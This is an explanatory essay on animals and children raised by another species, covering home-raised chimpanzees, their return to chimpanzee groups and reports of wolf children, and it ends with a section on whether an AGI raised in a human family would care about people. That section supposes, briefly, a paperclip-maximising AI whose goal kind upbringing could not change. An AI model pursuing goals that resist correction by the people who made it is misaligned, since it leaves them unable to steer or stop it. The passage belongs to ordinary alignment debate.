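Chimpanzees may come to prefer pictures of people even if they did not grow up in a human home. The Japanese primatologist Masayuki Tanaka let captive chimpanzees touch photographs of various primates on a screen and rewarded them whichever one they touched. Eight adults, all in captivity for more than 20 years, touched photographs of humans most often. Tanaka also tested three young chimpanzees that their own mothers were raising in a captive group. One always preferred chimpanzees, but the other two began to prefer humans at about five years old. Living around people who bring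 food and run experiments may therefore be enough to produce the preference. If a home-raised chimpanzee likes looking at people, that does not necessarily mean it thinks it is human.

The effect of early experience is clearer in monkeys, because researchers have controlled which faces they saw. In a study published in 2008, Yoichi Sugita raised infant Japanese macaques for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face. Their carers wore masks. When the monkeys were then shown photographs, they preferred faces to other objects but did not prefer monkey faces to human ones, and they could tell individuals of both species apart. After a month of seeing only human or only monkey faces, each monkey could easily tell apart only faces of the species it had seen, and had difficulty regaining the ability with the other species.

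These macaques had an unlearned interest in faces, and experience determined which species' faces they became good at, much as predispositions and learning work together in chicks. Some primates may be less flexible. *Face processing in animal models* reports that rhesus macaques strongly prefer the faces of their own species at three months. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* describes a similar experiment in which macaques saw no faces for their first year. They lacked the brain regions that normally respond to faces, although regions for hands and bodies had developed. The face regions remained weaker than usual even after the monkeys began seeing faces.

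Evidence on chimpanzees' brains is scarcer. *Neural representation of face familiarity in an awake chimpanzee* reports recordings of one chimpanzee's brain activity while it looked at faces. The response differed between familiar and unfamiliar chimpanzees, but not between familiar and unfamiliar people. The paper also cites behavioural work in which chimpanzees reared by humans were better at telling human faces apart than chimpanzee faces. Both findings concern how well a chimpanzee recognizes others, not how it classifies itself.

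### Sexual interest in people

When Lucy was in heat, she became excited by photographs of naked men in magazines and rubbed her genitals against them. Maurice Temerlin, who raised her, wrote that she also made advances to male visitors but avoided his embraces. If so, she was attracted to humans as a species but not to him, which resembles sexual imprinting as Lorenz described it. Wild female chimpanzees tend to avoid mating with close relatives, so she may have been treating Temerlin as a father.

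But Lucy had no male chimpanzee to choose instead, so her behaviour wasn't a choice test. She also treated photographs in general as if they were real, and would try to bite a picture of an apple.

Vonk and Vedder (2013), in *A Zoo-housed Chimpanzee's (Pan troglodytes) Responses to Potentially Arousing Stimuli*, came closer to a choice test with Joe, a 17-year-old male who had worked in entertainment. His early history is unknown, but people probably raised him by hand. He became sexually aroused around women he knew, yet did not try to mate with a female chimpanzee in the months he lived with her. However, she was in her thirties and never showed the full swelling that signals fertility, so a normally reared male might have ignored her too.

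The researchers showed Joe pairs of pictures on a touchscreen, one sexual and one aggressive, and rewarded him for choosing the sexual one. With pictures of apes, he was still guessing after 480 trials. With pictures of humans, he got 17 out of 20 right in the first session. The experimenter couldn't see him choose, so is unlikely to have cued him. In later tests that rewarded either choice, he preferred human pictures to ape pictures when both were sexual, but not when both were aggressive. He also preferred human genitals to those of other apes.

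Joe's choices may not all have been sexual. He showed no preference for female over male genitals, and he preferred pictures of eyes to both. Bare human skin could also have made the sexual pictures easy to tell from the aggressive ones. Vonk and Vedder tested only Joe, who had lived alone for most of a decade, so they could not separate the effects of human rearing from those of isolation.

In 1969 Charles Rogers and Richard Davenport reported that chimpanzees reared by humans had more trouble mating than those reared in complete isolation. Some of the isolated chimpanzees later mated with experienced partners. Lack of practice can't easily explain the difference, since the isolated animals had no company. Gallup suggests that the human-reared chimpanzees thought they were human. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require them to have any view of themselves, is that they had learned to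 be attracted to people, as Tex the whooping crane had.

Poor social skills or stress could also contribute. Vonk and Vedder cite a study in which human-reared chimpanzees groomed others less and failed more often when they tried to start interactions. In another study, atypical behaviour was no more common in human-reared chimpanzees than in mother-reared ones, but it was more common in those sent to another institution before they were three. Human-reared chimpanzees often have to move when people can no longer keep them, so some of the apparent damage from human rearing may come from losing the people who raised them.

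### Strength, attacks and removal

An adult chimpanzee is about one and a half times as strong as a person of the same weight and has large canine teeth, so it can be dangerous in a house even when it isn't hostile. The Temerlins gave Lucy up in 1977, when she was about twelve, and she went to Africa to learn to live among chimpanzees.

Nim became a problem much earlier. He bit his carers repeatedly and seriously wounded one teacher's face, and he was not yet four when Terrace sent him back to the Oklahoma institute where he was born. He was too young for adolescence to be the reason. His constant changes of carer may have made him harder to control, but young chimpanzees also bite one another, and human skin is easier to injure.

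The worst known attack by a home-raised chimpanzee happened in Stamford, Connecticut, in February 2009. Travis, a 13-year-old male, had lived with Sandra Herold since he was a few days old. He attacked her friend Charla Nash, whom he had known for years, and destroyed her hands and much of her face. Herold stabbed him trying to stop him, and a police officer shot him dead. Travis had evidently not learned to treat people as too fragile to attack. But male chimpanzees also maim and kill other chimpanzees, so the attack doesn't show which species he thought he or Nash belonged to. It also doesn't show how common such attacks are, because there is no good count of chimpanzees kept in homes.

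Chimpanzees could stay attached to people after they stopped sharing a home with them. Nim kissed a photograph of a favourite carer while he was still in the project. When Terrace visited him a year after it ended, Nim signed the names of things in an old picture book and looked delighted, though it seemed to be the book that pleased him. Washoe is a better example. Roger Fouts, who had worked with her in Nevada, moved with her to Oklahoma and later to Washington State with his wife Deborah. Washoe remained close to them until she died in 2007, after 37 years of living with other chimpanzees.

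## Returning human-raised apes to their own species

People can rarely keep an adult chimpanzee at home, so most home-raised chimpanzees eventually have to live with others of their species. Introducing them is risky, because chimpanzees from different communities are usually hostile to each other and sometimes kill each other. An ape can learn to get on with its own species and still be drawn to people, so living peacefully in a group doesn't prove that its preferences have changed.

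### Introducing an ape to a group

Sanctuaries and zoos usually introduce a newcomer in stages. Staff watch for grooming, in which one chimpanzee picks through another's hair. Chimpanzees form and maintain friendships this way, so one that never grooms is probably not well integrated into its group.

| Stage | What staff do | A sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | Keep the newcomer apart, check its health and let it get used to its food, quarters and keepers | It won't eat, or stays highly stressed for months |
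| Visual contact | Let it see residents through a barrier | It keeps threatening them or hiding |
| First partner | Put it with one compatible resident | It fights or avoids every partner they try |
| Small groups | Add residents two or three at a time | It copes only when its first partner is there |
| Full group | Leave it with the others for whole days | It sits apart and grooms nobody |
| Release, for some apes | Move a group to an island or forest | It waits for people to feed it |

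Serres-Corral, Carbajal and López-Béjar (2026) followed one such introduction for 39 weeks at Fundació MONA, a rescue centre in Catalonia. Suzie, a 48-year-old who had been a performer and then a pet, had spent the previous decade alone. For the first four weeks she could hear the other chimpanzees but hardly see them. She then met residents in two adjoining cages, with keepers controlling the passage between them, first one at a time for four weeks and then in twos and threes for another four. After a month's break the meetings resumed and gradually grew to four or five residents. Once she had formed stronger bonds, she spent whole days with residents in the large outdoor enclosures. She was living alone again in the last four weeks, so the study doesn't show whether she could live in a group permanently.

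Suzie's stress hormones took 118 days to return to their baseline, which was similar to the residents' usual level. Friendly contact depended partly on whether Tom, an adult male, was there. He had been the first to make friendly physical contact with her, and keepers used him as a go-between. Residents that had lived with other chimpanzees in infancy were more likely to be friendly to her, and meetings with those that had lived alone were more likely to involve aggression. This suggests that the first partner should have a fairly normal social background. But Suzie met only nine residents, and staff decided who met her and when.

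An ape's age on arrival seems to matter less than one might expect, at least after it has settled in. Crailsheim, Stüger and colleagues (2020), in *Early life experience and alterations of group composition*, studied 18 former pets and performers at the same centre over 12 years. Those that had arrived as adults groomed about as much as those that had arrived younger. However, some apes never settle in. Jacobson, Freeman and colleagues (2017), in *Atypical experiences of captive chimpanzees*, mention a female who had been a solitary pet for over 30 years, and keepers had been unable to introduce her to other chimpanzees.

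A zoo can try to find an infant ape a foster mother of its own species. In 2013 keepers at Cincinnati Zoo wore furry vests to carry Gladys, a baby gorilla whose mother had not cared for her, until an adult female called M'Linzi took over. As with the black robin chicks that went back to robin nests, the aim is to return the infant while it is still learning from whoever rears it. Freeman and Ross (2014), in *The impact of atypical early histories on pet or performer chimpanzees*, cite research on gorillas in North American zoos as evidence that primates reared by people often breed less successfully.

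### Lucy in The Gambia

Lucy went almost straight from a human home to a West African nature reserve. In 1977 the Temerlins flew there with her and Janis Carter, a graduate student who had worked part-time cleaning Lucy's cage. The Temerlins left after a few weeks, and Carter planned to stay for three weeks. In Radiolab's *Lucy, the epilogue* (2010), Carter recalls that she felt unable to leave because Lucy's hair had begun to fall out and Lucy was getting skin infections.

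After more than a year, Carter took Lucy and several other former captives to an island in the Gambia River. She showed them which fruits and leaves to eat, but they were more interested in her toothbrush and cooking things. She persuaded some British army officers to build a large metal cage and bring it to the island by helicopter. She lived in it to keep the chimpanzees away from her and her belongings.

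Within about a year, most of the chimpanzees had lost interest in Carter and were finding their own food. Lucy stayed by the cage, signing for Carter to come out. Carter tried to ignore her, but if Carter looked at her, Lucy signed "hurt". Carter ate ants and sticky fig latex in front of her as an example, but Lucy turned her head away, and Carter had to throw Lucy food to keep her from starving. This went on for years. Then one day they fell asleep on the ground after a long walk, and when Carter woke, Lucy offered her a leaf. Carter offered it back, and Lucy ate it. After that, Lucy began to go off and forage.

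Carter later moved off the island and returned after about a year with Lucy's mirror, some books and drawing materials. Lucy looked at them, hugged Carter tightly and then left with the other chimpanzees without turning round. The hug suggests that Lucy was still attached to Carter. Her departure is the closest thing in her story to a test of which species she would choose, but it is limited evidence that she preferred chimpanzees, because it was a single meeting and Carter had spent years sending her away.

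Stella Brewer, who founded the rehabilitation project, thought it had been wrong to put Lucy through it. In a letter published by Animal People as *Did poachers really kill Lucy, the sign language chimp?* (2006), she writes that Lucy never truly adapted, stayed underweight and never gave birth. Brewer had wanted her to retire to an island with a few other chimpanzees and a supply of familiar food, toys and magazines. Lucy's childlessness could mean she was not attracted to male chimpanzees, but poor health could also explain it.

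Lucy disappeared in September 1987, and only her bones were found. Carter believes Lucy walked up to a stranger who shot her, and bases this partly on the absence of any skin. Brewer replies that the bones had lain for weeks in the rainy season, among wild pigs and hyenas, so one wouldn't expect to find skin or the small bones of the hands and feet. Lucy may have died because she trusted people, but her remains are not evidence of it.

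Staying close to the chimpanzees was also dangerous for Carter. Smithsonian's *35 Who Made a Difference* reports that in 1985 a young male, Dash, dragged her a long way before she escaped by rolling into the water. The project worked for many of the other chimpanzees. According to Conservation Evidence, a database of conservation studies, the number of chimpanzees on the islands rose from 50 to 69 between 1979 and 2004, with birth and death rates close to those in the wild.

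### Release into the wild

Brewer's own first release, in Senegal, had mixed results too. According to WIS Archive's *Return to Nature*, an experienced female, Tina, led the way and the others began to live wild. One male, William, would not leave Brewer, so she took him back to the reserve in The Gambia. Having a competent chimpanzee to follow may help, but it is evidently not enough for an animal that prefers to stay with a person.

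The best-documented release took place in the Republic of Congo. In *Survival, interactions with conspecifics and reproduction in 37 chimpanzees*, Goossens, Setchell and colleagues (2005) report on eight years of monitoring. Of the 37 chimpanzees released, 23 were still in the release area, five were confirmed dead and nine were unaccounted for. Survival was therefore between 62 and 86 per cent, depending on how many of those nine survived.

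Released females regularly spent time with wild chimpanzees, and Goossens and colleagues consider adolescent females the best candidates for release. They advise against releasing males where wild chimpanzees live, because the residents are likely to kill them. Some released animals also bred with one another. In *Successful reproduction in wild-released orphan chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes)*, Goossens and colleagues used genetic tests to show that an infant born to a released female had a released father.

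National Geographic's *Meet Tatu and Loulis* states that it is impossible to introduce captive-raised chimpanzees to the wild. The Congo release doesn't clearly contradict this, because those chimpanzees had all been born in the wild. Most had presumably spent time with their mothers in a forest, whereas Lucy was two days old when people took her from hers.

### Washoe and Nim among chimpanzees

Washoe never had to give up the company of the people who had worked with her since she was young. In Oklahoma she mated with other chimpanzees and gave birth, but her infants died. In 1979 Roger Fouts brought her a ten-month-old male, Loulis, and she adopted him. Her carers almost entirely avoided signing in front of Loulis, but he still learned dozens of signs from her and other chimpanzees.

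Washoe's success in living with other chimpanzees doesn't show that she would have fitted into an ordinary group. Moja, Tatu and Dar, who lived with her and Loulis, had also grown up with the Gardners and could sign.

Nim had much less continuity. He went back to the Oklahoma institute. Science News' *A ‘talking’ ape’s death signals the end of an era* reports that he later moved between biomedical laboratories before reaching a sanctuary in Texas, where he died. If he had trouble with other chimpanzees, it would be hard to tell how much came from his human childhood and how much from what followed.

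### Former pets and performers as adults

Larger studies are better than these life stories for finding out which effects last. Freeman and Ross observed 60 chimpanzees for a total of 1,385 hours. The animals, 36 of them former pets or performers, all lived with other chimpanzees in American zoos and sanctuaries. The researchers used old records to work out how much of its first four years each animal had spent with chimpanzees and how much with people. The table gives the average percentage of time that 59 of the chimpanzees spent on each activity.

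| Early company | Number | Grooming others | Being groomed | Sexual behaviour | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people | 6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 20.3 |
| Both | 32 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.14 | 33.2 |
| Mostly chimpanzees | 21 | 8.6 | 6.5 | 0.54 | 22.1 |

The chimpanzees in the middle row had spent roughly a third to two-thirds of their early lives with their own species, yet they groomed others hardly more than chimpanzees raised mostly by people did. Part of the reason may be the type of company they had, since a young performer's companions are often other performers, which also grew up without their mothers.

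The animals' current surroundings could also contribute to the difference, since animals with similar histories tended to live at the same institutions. Some human-raised chimpanzees groomed normally, so the averages can't predict how any one chimpanzee will turn out.

Chimpanzees raised mostly among their own species showed one abnormal behaviour, eating faeces, more often than the others did, probably because they had learned it from one another. Hair-plucking and repetitive movements such as rocking were most common on average in the six raised mostly by people, but these differences were not statistically reliable.

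Isolation may explain more of the abnormal behaviour than human company does. Chen, Pipolo and colleagues (2024), in *The Lasting Impact of Social Isolation*, observed ten former pets and performers at the centre in Catalonia. Three of them, which had lived in isolation until their rescue at ages 18, 24 and 29, accounted for 81 per cent of the abnormal behaviour. Tom, Suzie's go-between, was 26 when he was rescued but had lived with other chimpanzees, and he behaved abnormally in only 0.4 per cent of observations. With only ten animals, this evidence is suggestive at best.

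Stress can also persist. Jacobson and colleagues measured the stress hormone cortisol in the hair of 60 chimpanzees and found higher levels in those that had spent more of their lives with people. The correlation between cortisol and time with chimpanzees was −0.32, so social history accounted for only about a tenth of the variation.

### Losing a mother, or living with people?

Former laboratory chimpanzees help separate these two explanations because they lost their mothers without gaining a human family. Kalcher-Sommersguter, Preuschoft and colleagues (2015), in *Early maternal loss affects social integration of chimpanzees throughout their lifetime*, studied 18 that had come from the wild and then lived alone in cages for decades. Ten had arrived at the laboratory at about one year old, and eight when a few years older. After up to two years in groups, only two of the ten early arrivals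 groomed anyone, compared with seven of the eight later ones. Some early and some later arrivals had become more tolerant of others nearby, so sitting near another chimpanzee seems easier to relearn than grooming it.

The researchers also compared seven zoo chimpanzees that had lost their mothers in the wild with 16 raised by their mothers in zoos. The orphans had received care from people or grown up with other young chimpanzees. They groomed less than the mother-raised chimpanzees, even though some had lived in stable groups for more than 40 years. Observations from about 30 years earlier showed similarly little grooming in orphans in their prime, so old age wasn't the reason.

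Reimers, Schwarzenberger and Preuschoft (2007), in *Rehabilitation of research chimpanzees*, found that early separation and long isolation were associated with timidity, low rank and greater sensitivity to stress. In *Long-Term Evaluation of Abnormal Behavior in Adult Ex-laboratory Chimpanzees* (2013), Kalcher-Sommersguter and colleagues report that abnormal behaviour did not decline overall in the two years after the laboratory chimpanzees joined groups, although the most severe forms, including self-injury, became rarer. In the second year, abnormal behaviour took up 21 per cent of observations of the early arrivals and 8 per cent of observations of the later ones.

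Losing a mother early can therefore do lasting damage even to apes that humans didn't raise, but it doesn't always. *Early Trauma Leaves No Social Signature in Sanctuary-Housed Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes)* (van Leeuwen, Bruinstroop and Haun, 2022) compared 42 orphans at Chimfunshi, a sanctuary in Zambia, with 36 chimpanzees raised there by their mothers. The two groups did not differ in the size of the parties they joined, how often they sat near others or how much they took part in grooming. The orphans had arrived at about three years old on average, spent a short time with people and then joined other chimpanzees in large forest enclosures.

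This is the most hopeful result, though the study counted grooming given and received together, so it could have missed orphans that were groomed but seldom groomed others. Many of the mothers at Chimfunshi were presumably orphans too, which may have made the two groups more alike. *Psychological health of orphan bonobos and chimpanzees in African sanctuaries* also found little sign of lasting harm. The orphans' cortisol levels were similar to those of zoo apes and of sanctuary apes living with their mothers.

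None of these studies offered the apes a choice between people and chimpanzees, so better social skills don't show that the apes lost interest in people. Two of the 18 former laboratory chimpanzees masturbated at people even while living in groups. Both were born in the wild and had not been raised by human parents, so years with people as their main company may be enough to create or maintain an interest in people.

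Human company may affect mating more than it affects grooming. Rogers and Davenport's human-reared chimpanzees had more trouble mating than those reared in isolation, and Freeman and Ross saw no sexual behaviour in their six chimpanzees raised mostly by people. But Washoe mated with chimpanzees after several years in a human household. Unlike Lucy, she had probably spent her first months with her mother, and she was only about five when she moved in with other chimpanzees.

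## How to judge reports of children raised by animals

Some children are said to have grown up among wolves or monkeys. Usually nobody can confirm where they lived or who looked after them, as someone can for a chimpanzee raised by people. Writers often call such children "feral", but the word covers three very different histories.

Some of these children were locked up by people. An American girl known as Genie was kept in one room from about 20 months of age until the authorities discovered her in 1970, when she was 13. Other children survived alone. Marie-Angélique Memmie Le Blanc, a Native American girl, lived wild in French forests for ten years until villagers caught her in 1731, and she later learned to read and write. Neither girl was raised by animals. Only a third group, children supposedly reared by animals, can show how such an upbringing affects a child.

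Lists of feral children mix these histories. Bobbe mentions one list with 52 cases and another with 35, including 12 from India. Both include Kaspar Hauser, a German youth who said he had grown up in a dark cell, so neither total shows how many children had lived with animals. Serge Aroles, a French surgeon, searched archives for every case reported between 1304 and 1954 and accepted only Le Blanc's.

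### Five questions to ask

| Question | Good evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone independent see the child living with the animals? | Several people separately saw an animal feed or shelter the child | Someone found the child near a den |
| Did anyone record it at the time? | Dated letters, police reports or medical notes | Memories, or a diary rewritten years later |
| Could the animal have fed and kept a child of that age? | Enough suitable food, and a way for the child to keep up | One friendly animal |
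| What was the child like before? | Medical records, or relatives who remember the child walking and talking | Guesses based on later behaviour |
| Who profits from the story? | Witnesses with nothing to gain, or an account older than any payment | A single teller who earns money or fame from it |

Woerner, writing for a German wolf society, points out that nearly all wolf-child reports were written by people who were not there when the child was found and never saw the foster animals. ERBzine reprints a report from 1850 with a rare eyewitness, an Indian trooper who saw a she-wolf leave her den with three cubs and a small boy on all fours. But the writer was repeating the trooper's story, and one sighting can't show that the wolf had fed the boy.

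Even recent facts can be hard to establish without records. The Los Angeles Times' *Stranger Things Have Happened in India* describes a reporter's attempt in 1985 to check the story of Ramu, a "wolf boy" who had supposedly just died. One man said that Ramu had died years before and that the boy who had just died was another wolf boy, Bhaloo. An editor at The Times of India said Bhaloo was a myth.

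The third question is particularly difficult for reports of children raised by wolves. A wolf pup stops nursing at about two months and leaves the den soon afterwards. A she-wolf has at most one litter a year, so for most of the year she has no milk for a human baby. The baby also can't follow her on foot. Wolves do sometimes carry off children, but usually as prey. Roundglass Sustain's *Operation Bhediya* reports that animal attacks blamed on wolves killed nine children and a woman within months in the Indian district of Bahraich. These facts don't rule out adoption when a wolf picks up a baby, but they make it much less likely.

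### Amala and Kamala

The best-known wolf children are two girls whom Joseph Singh, an Indian missionary, brought to his orphanage in Midnapore, Bengal, in 1920. He guessed that Kamala was about eight years old and Amala about 18 months. Amala died in 1921 and Kamala in 1929. Singh's diary about them appeared in 1942 in a book by Singh and the American anthropologist Robert Zingg.

The girls certainly existed. The American sociologist William Ogburn confirmed this when he went to Bengal in 1951, and there are photographs of Kamala. The dispute is about where they had been before.

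Singh told more than one story about how he found the girls. In 1926 the newspaper The Statesman printed his statement that a man in the jungle had given them to him, and that he had first seen them in a sort of cage near the man's house. In his diary, he and his helpers dig them out of a wolf den. Papers Past's *In Wolves Lair*, a 1926 press report, gives a third version from Bishop Pakenham-Walsh, who had visited the orphanage. In his version, the girls bolt from the den on all fours and hide in a bush, villagers pen them up until Singh can return for them, and they refuse to touch meat. According to the diary extracts in New Learning Online's *The Wolf Children of Godamuri*, they were huddled in a corner of the den with two cubs and were very fond of raw meat.

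Inglis (1977), reviewing Charles Maclean's book on the case, thinks Singh hid the den story at first to protect the girls from publicity. That is possible, and the bishop's account shows that the den was part of the story by 1926, so Singh didn't invent it when he looked for a publisher in the 1930s. But a wish to avoid publicity doesn't explain why the versions that include a den disagree with each other.

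Singh's diary names two Englishmen, Henry Richards and Peter Rose, as witnesses to the capture. Inglis reasonably asks why Singh would invent witnesses who could expose him, but nobody had traced either man.

The best evidence for the den comes from Maclean's 1975 interviews with 41 people. Risan (2025), in *Wolves, humans and a new moral order of life*, used Maclean's original notes and counted 17 people who had met the girls. Four others who lived near the site, along with a witness from Ogburn's visit, support Singh's account of the capture. Risan argues that Maclean's four witnesses couldn't have learned it from the diary, because they spoke no English and nobody had translated it into an Indian language. But they could have heard the story from neighbours over 55 years. Even if all five were right, they saw two girls come out of a den, and the anthropologist Ashley Montagu pointed out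 in 1943 that this would not prove that wolves had brought them there or fed them.

### Singh's diary as a record

In the text of *The Diary of the Wolf-Children of Midnapore* on midnapore.in, Singh arranges his observations by topic, such as eating, sleeping and walking, rather than by day, and attaches dates to them. Some of the dates are impossible. He describes how the girls kept cool on 15 June 1920, four months before he says he found them. He also writes that "they" ran from fire in December 1921, when Amala had been dead for three months. He could simply have written the wrong year, but people make that kind of mistake when they write things up later.

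Some of what he describes is also impossible. He writes that the girls' eyes had a "blue glare" when they looked at things at night. Wolves' eyes shine because they have a reflective layer behind the retina, which humans lack and can't develop through upbringing.

Singh had no direct knowledge of how the girls had lived. He states that Kamala had spent eight years with the wolves and Amala a year and a half, but these figures are just his guesses at their ages, so he was assuming that wolves had raised both from birth. The bishop thought the girls were probably not sisters, and supposed that the same she-wolf had found one baby and then another six years later. In that case the wolf would have been about ten when the diggers killed her, which is old for a wild wolf. Risan mentions that several female wolves in Alaska produced milk for one litter. Extra nursing females would help a baby in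 spring, but not for the rest of the year.

Singh needed money for the orphanage, and Zingg later sent him 500 dollars in royalties, so he had a motive to exaggerate in the 1930s. But profit is a poor explanation for everything he said in 1926. The girls had been at the orphanage for years before the story reached the newspapers, and Kirkus Reviews (1978) describes Singh as trying to avoid turning them into a sideshow.

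### What supporters and critics made of the girls

Arnold Gesell, a well-known child psychologist at Yale, accepted that Kamala had lived among wolves for most of her childhood. According to Kirkus Reviews' *Wolf Child and Human Child*, he believed that living with wolves had made her nocturnal and shaped her body and mind, and that at 17 she had reached only the level of a three-year-old. Inglis reports that he eventually backed down. Maclean and Risan both concluded that the story was largely true.

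Supporters also point to details that Singh is unlikely to have made up, such as Kamala's brief passion for fried eggs and her obsession with red things. These details are good evidence that he was watching a real child, but they have no bearing on whether wolves raised her.

In 1959 the psychologist Bruno Bettelheim argued that Kamala was autistic and that her family had probably abandoned her. He compared her with pupils at his school in Chicago, some of whom bit and scratched, preferred raw food, ate straight from the plate with their mouths and were active at night. The comparison shows that a child can do all these things without having lived with wolves.

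Bettelheim's diagnosis of autism is much weaker. Maher, in *Wolf Girls and Mechanical Boys*, notes that Bettelheim never met Kamala and relied mainly on Singh's account. If the diary is too unreliable to prove that wolves raised her, it can't support a diagnosis either. Bettelheim's main comparison, a girl called Anna, had spent her first years hiding from the Nazis in a dugout in Poland, so deprivation could explain some of her behaviour too. He also blamed autism on cold mothers, a theory researchers have since abandoned.

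Aroles went further in 2007 and called the story a hoax. His main findings are:

- Singh wrote the surviving diary after 1935, at least six years after Kamala's death.
- The photographs of two girls on all fours date from 1937 and show other children.
- The orphanage's doctor said Kamala had none of the physical oddities that Singh described.
- People interviewed in 1951 and 1952 said that Singh beat Kamala to make her perform for visitors.
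- Kamala had Rett syndrome, a genetic disorder that mostly affects girls.

The doctor's statement is the most damaging, because he knew Kamala. Aroles may have dated a later copy of the diary, because Inglis reports that Oxford University Press received a manuscript in 1935.

Risan objects that Aroles offers no proof about the photographs, and finds that a picture of Kamala in the diary looks like one from a 1926 newspaper. But the diary picture shows her standing, so the comparison can't establish who the two girls on all fours were.

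The Rett diagnosis is the least convincing of Aroles's claims. Girls with the disorder typically lose the use of their hands and most of their speech in early childhood, but Kamala was still learning words in her teens, and a photograph shows her up a tree. The disorder also affects only about one in 10,000 girls, so it is very unlikely that both girls had it.

Singh probably took in two badly neglected girls, and they may have spent some time near wolves. But the claim that wolves raised them from infancy fails every question in the checklist except perhaps the last.

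### Three modern cases

Oxana Malaya, born in Ukraine in 1983, has the best-supported history of contact with animals. Her parents drank heavily, and from the age of about three she lived largely with the dogs behind their house. When the authorities removed her about five years later, she barked and ran on all fours. She learned to speak fluently, though a psychologist who tested her as an adult put her abilities at about the level of a six-year-old. But she was living at her parents' home, so people may have kept feeding her. The dogs gave her company and probably warmth, but that isn't the same as rearing her.

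John Ssebunya's story is harder to check. He ran away into the Ugandan forest at about three, after his father killed his mother. A villager found him among vervet monkeys in 1991, so at least one witness saw him with the animals. He later said the monkeys had given him roots and nuts, but that is a small child's memory, and he may have picked up food they dropped. He learned to talk and sang in a choir, which makes a severe earlier disability unlikely.

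Marcos Rodríguez Pantoja was about seven when his father handed him over to work with a goatherd in the mountains of southern Spain. The goatherd soon disappeared, and the boy lived mostly alone until the Civil Guard found him in 1965, when he was 19. He said that a she-wolf had let him eat with her cubs. The anthropologist Gabriel Janer Manila, who interviewed him at length in the 1970s, believed that he had survived by his own skill and had imagined much of the animals' affection. Rodríguez Pantoja told him the story more than 30 years before a 2010 film made it famous, so he didn't invent it for the film. His isolation is credible, but his case is mainly one of a child surviving alone rather than being raised by animals. He could also talk before he met any wolves, and must have known he was human.

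### Why barking is not a belief

A child who barks or laps up water may have copied an animal, but that doesn't show self-classification, the hardest of the four meanings of species identity to test. Donald Kellogg copied the calls of Gua, the chimpanzee his parents were raising with him, and nobody concluded that he thought he was a chimpanzee. A child might bark because dogs or adults respond to it.

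Some behaviour that looks like imitation of animals may have a simpler cause. By 1926 Kamala could walk upright, but Singh noted that she went down on her hands and knees or on all fours when she wanted to go faster. Her knees and hips didn't straighten fully, so this was probably the quickest way for her to move. Singh read both animal and human identities into her behaviour. In 1927 he wrote that she had "learned to identify herself with the children", because she left her biscuit on the table when the others had to go without. She may have wanted to be treated as they were, or simply copied them when they left.

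It is also impossible to separate the effects of animals from those of neglect. A child living with animals has almost always lost human care and conversation, and has often gone hungry. Parents may also be more likely to abandon a child who is already disabled. The podcast Skeptoid argues that most so-called feral children were disabled, neglected or both, though they often did take on some animal behaviour. Researchers would need to compare such children with others who were equally healthy at first and equally neglected but had no animals for company, and nobody could ethically set up that comparison.

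The cases suggest that a child can survive for years with very little human care, that some animals will tolerate a child nearby, and that the child may pick up some of their sounds and movements. They provide almost no evidence of which species such a child would prefer. The Singhs might have learned something about this by letting Kamala choose between children and the cubs from the den, but Risan writes that the cubs had gone to the local market for sale.

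## What the animal cases suggest about an AGI raised among people

Some AI researchers hope that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work people can, would come to care about people if it grew up among them. In 2017 David Jilk and colleagues proposed a version of this idea for an AGI modelled on the human brain. Developers would first give it basic drives like those that make people seek one another's company, and a loving human family would then raise it. Jilk and colleagues thought an AGI might need such drives to become intelligent at all, as well as friendly.

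### Upbringing without the right drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, agrees that the drives have to come first, and argues that a loving family can't replace them. He points out that when people have raised wolves and chimpanzees kindly at home, the result has often been terrible injuries. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, had argued earlier that children respond to kind parents by becoming kind because evolution gave them that response. Kind parents, he argued, wouldn't change the goal of an AI that only wanted to make as many paperclips as possible.

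The attacks are weaker evidence than Byrnes suggests, since chimpanzees have many social drives and maim one another too. A better example is the wolf pups that were warier of strangers than dog puppies were, despite having had far more human contact. In most of the animal cases, rearing changed which species an animal followed or courted, but the animal already had the urge to follow or court something. A family raising an AGI without any social drives would have no such urge to redirect.

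One of Jilk's co-authors no longer thinks the 2017 approach is adequate. In a later online comment, the co-author argues that developers probably won't copy human social drives successfully, because they are so hard to reverse-engineer. Even if developers did, the co-author argues, people with normal drives behave well only in certain social settings, which an AGI wouldn't share. The co-author blames slavery and genocide partly on ordinary people who believed what suited them or were afraid to oppose their peers. This second objection is more serious, because it would apply even to a perfect copy of human drives. Jilk has kept to the original idea. His later essay *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself* recommends an AGI "educated and reared much like a human child".

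Byrnes thinks raising an AGI in a human family would probably work if the AGI had the right drives, but might be too slow. He estimates that an AGI could learn 1,000 times as fast as a person, and so get 20 years of experience in about a week. If its training also included 5,000 hours of conversation in real time, that alone would take 30 weeks. A company that skipped the conversations would be far ahead. Byrnes suggests that an AGI might learn most of what it needs by watching videos of people, which developers can speed up.

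### Imprinting as an algorithm

In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, an essay he last revised in 2025, Byrnes sketches how a gosling's brain might carry out filial imprinting. He divides the brain into a part that learns almost everything from scratch and an inborn part that supplies drives and reflexes. The learning part starts without any concept of a mother, so the inborn part needs a way to attach the urge to follow to the right thing. His solution has four steps:

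1. An inborn detector looks for anything roughly like a mother. It must be very crude, since goslings also follow boots and boxes.
2. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, each detection sends a training signal to a learned circuit that Byrnes labels "MOMMY". The signal makes the circuit respond more strongly to whatever the gosling is looking at.
3. The training signal then stops for good, and the circuit never changes again.
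4. From then on, the circuit's response helps to produce a reward whenever the gosling is near the object and looking at it, so the gosling learns to stay close.

Byrnes warns that he hasn't read the imprinting literature deeply. His third step is too rigid, because chicks can come to prefer a second coloured ball, and an injection of thyroid hormone can reopen their sensitive period. The rest of his sketch resembles Johnson and Horn's theory of imprinting in chicks, except that in their theory the inborn attraction only brings the chick close to its mother, whereas Byrnes's detector determines what the gosling learns about. Developers would have to control who an AGI spent time with when young if it learned as Johnson and Horn describe, but would mainly need a good detector if it learned as Byrnes describes.

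### Categories that freeze and categories that stay open

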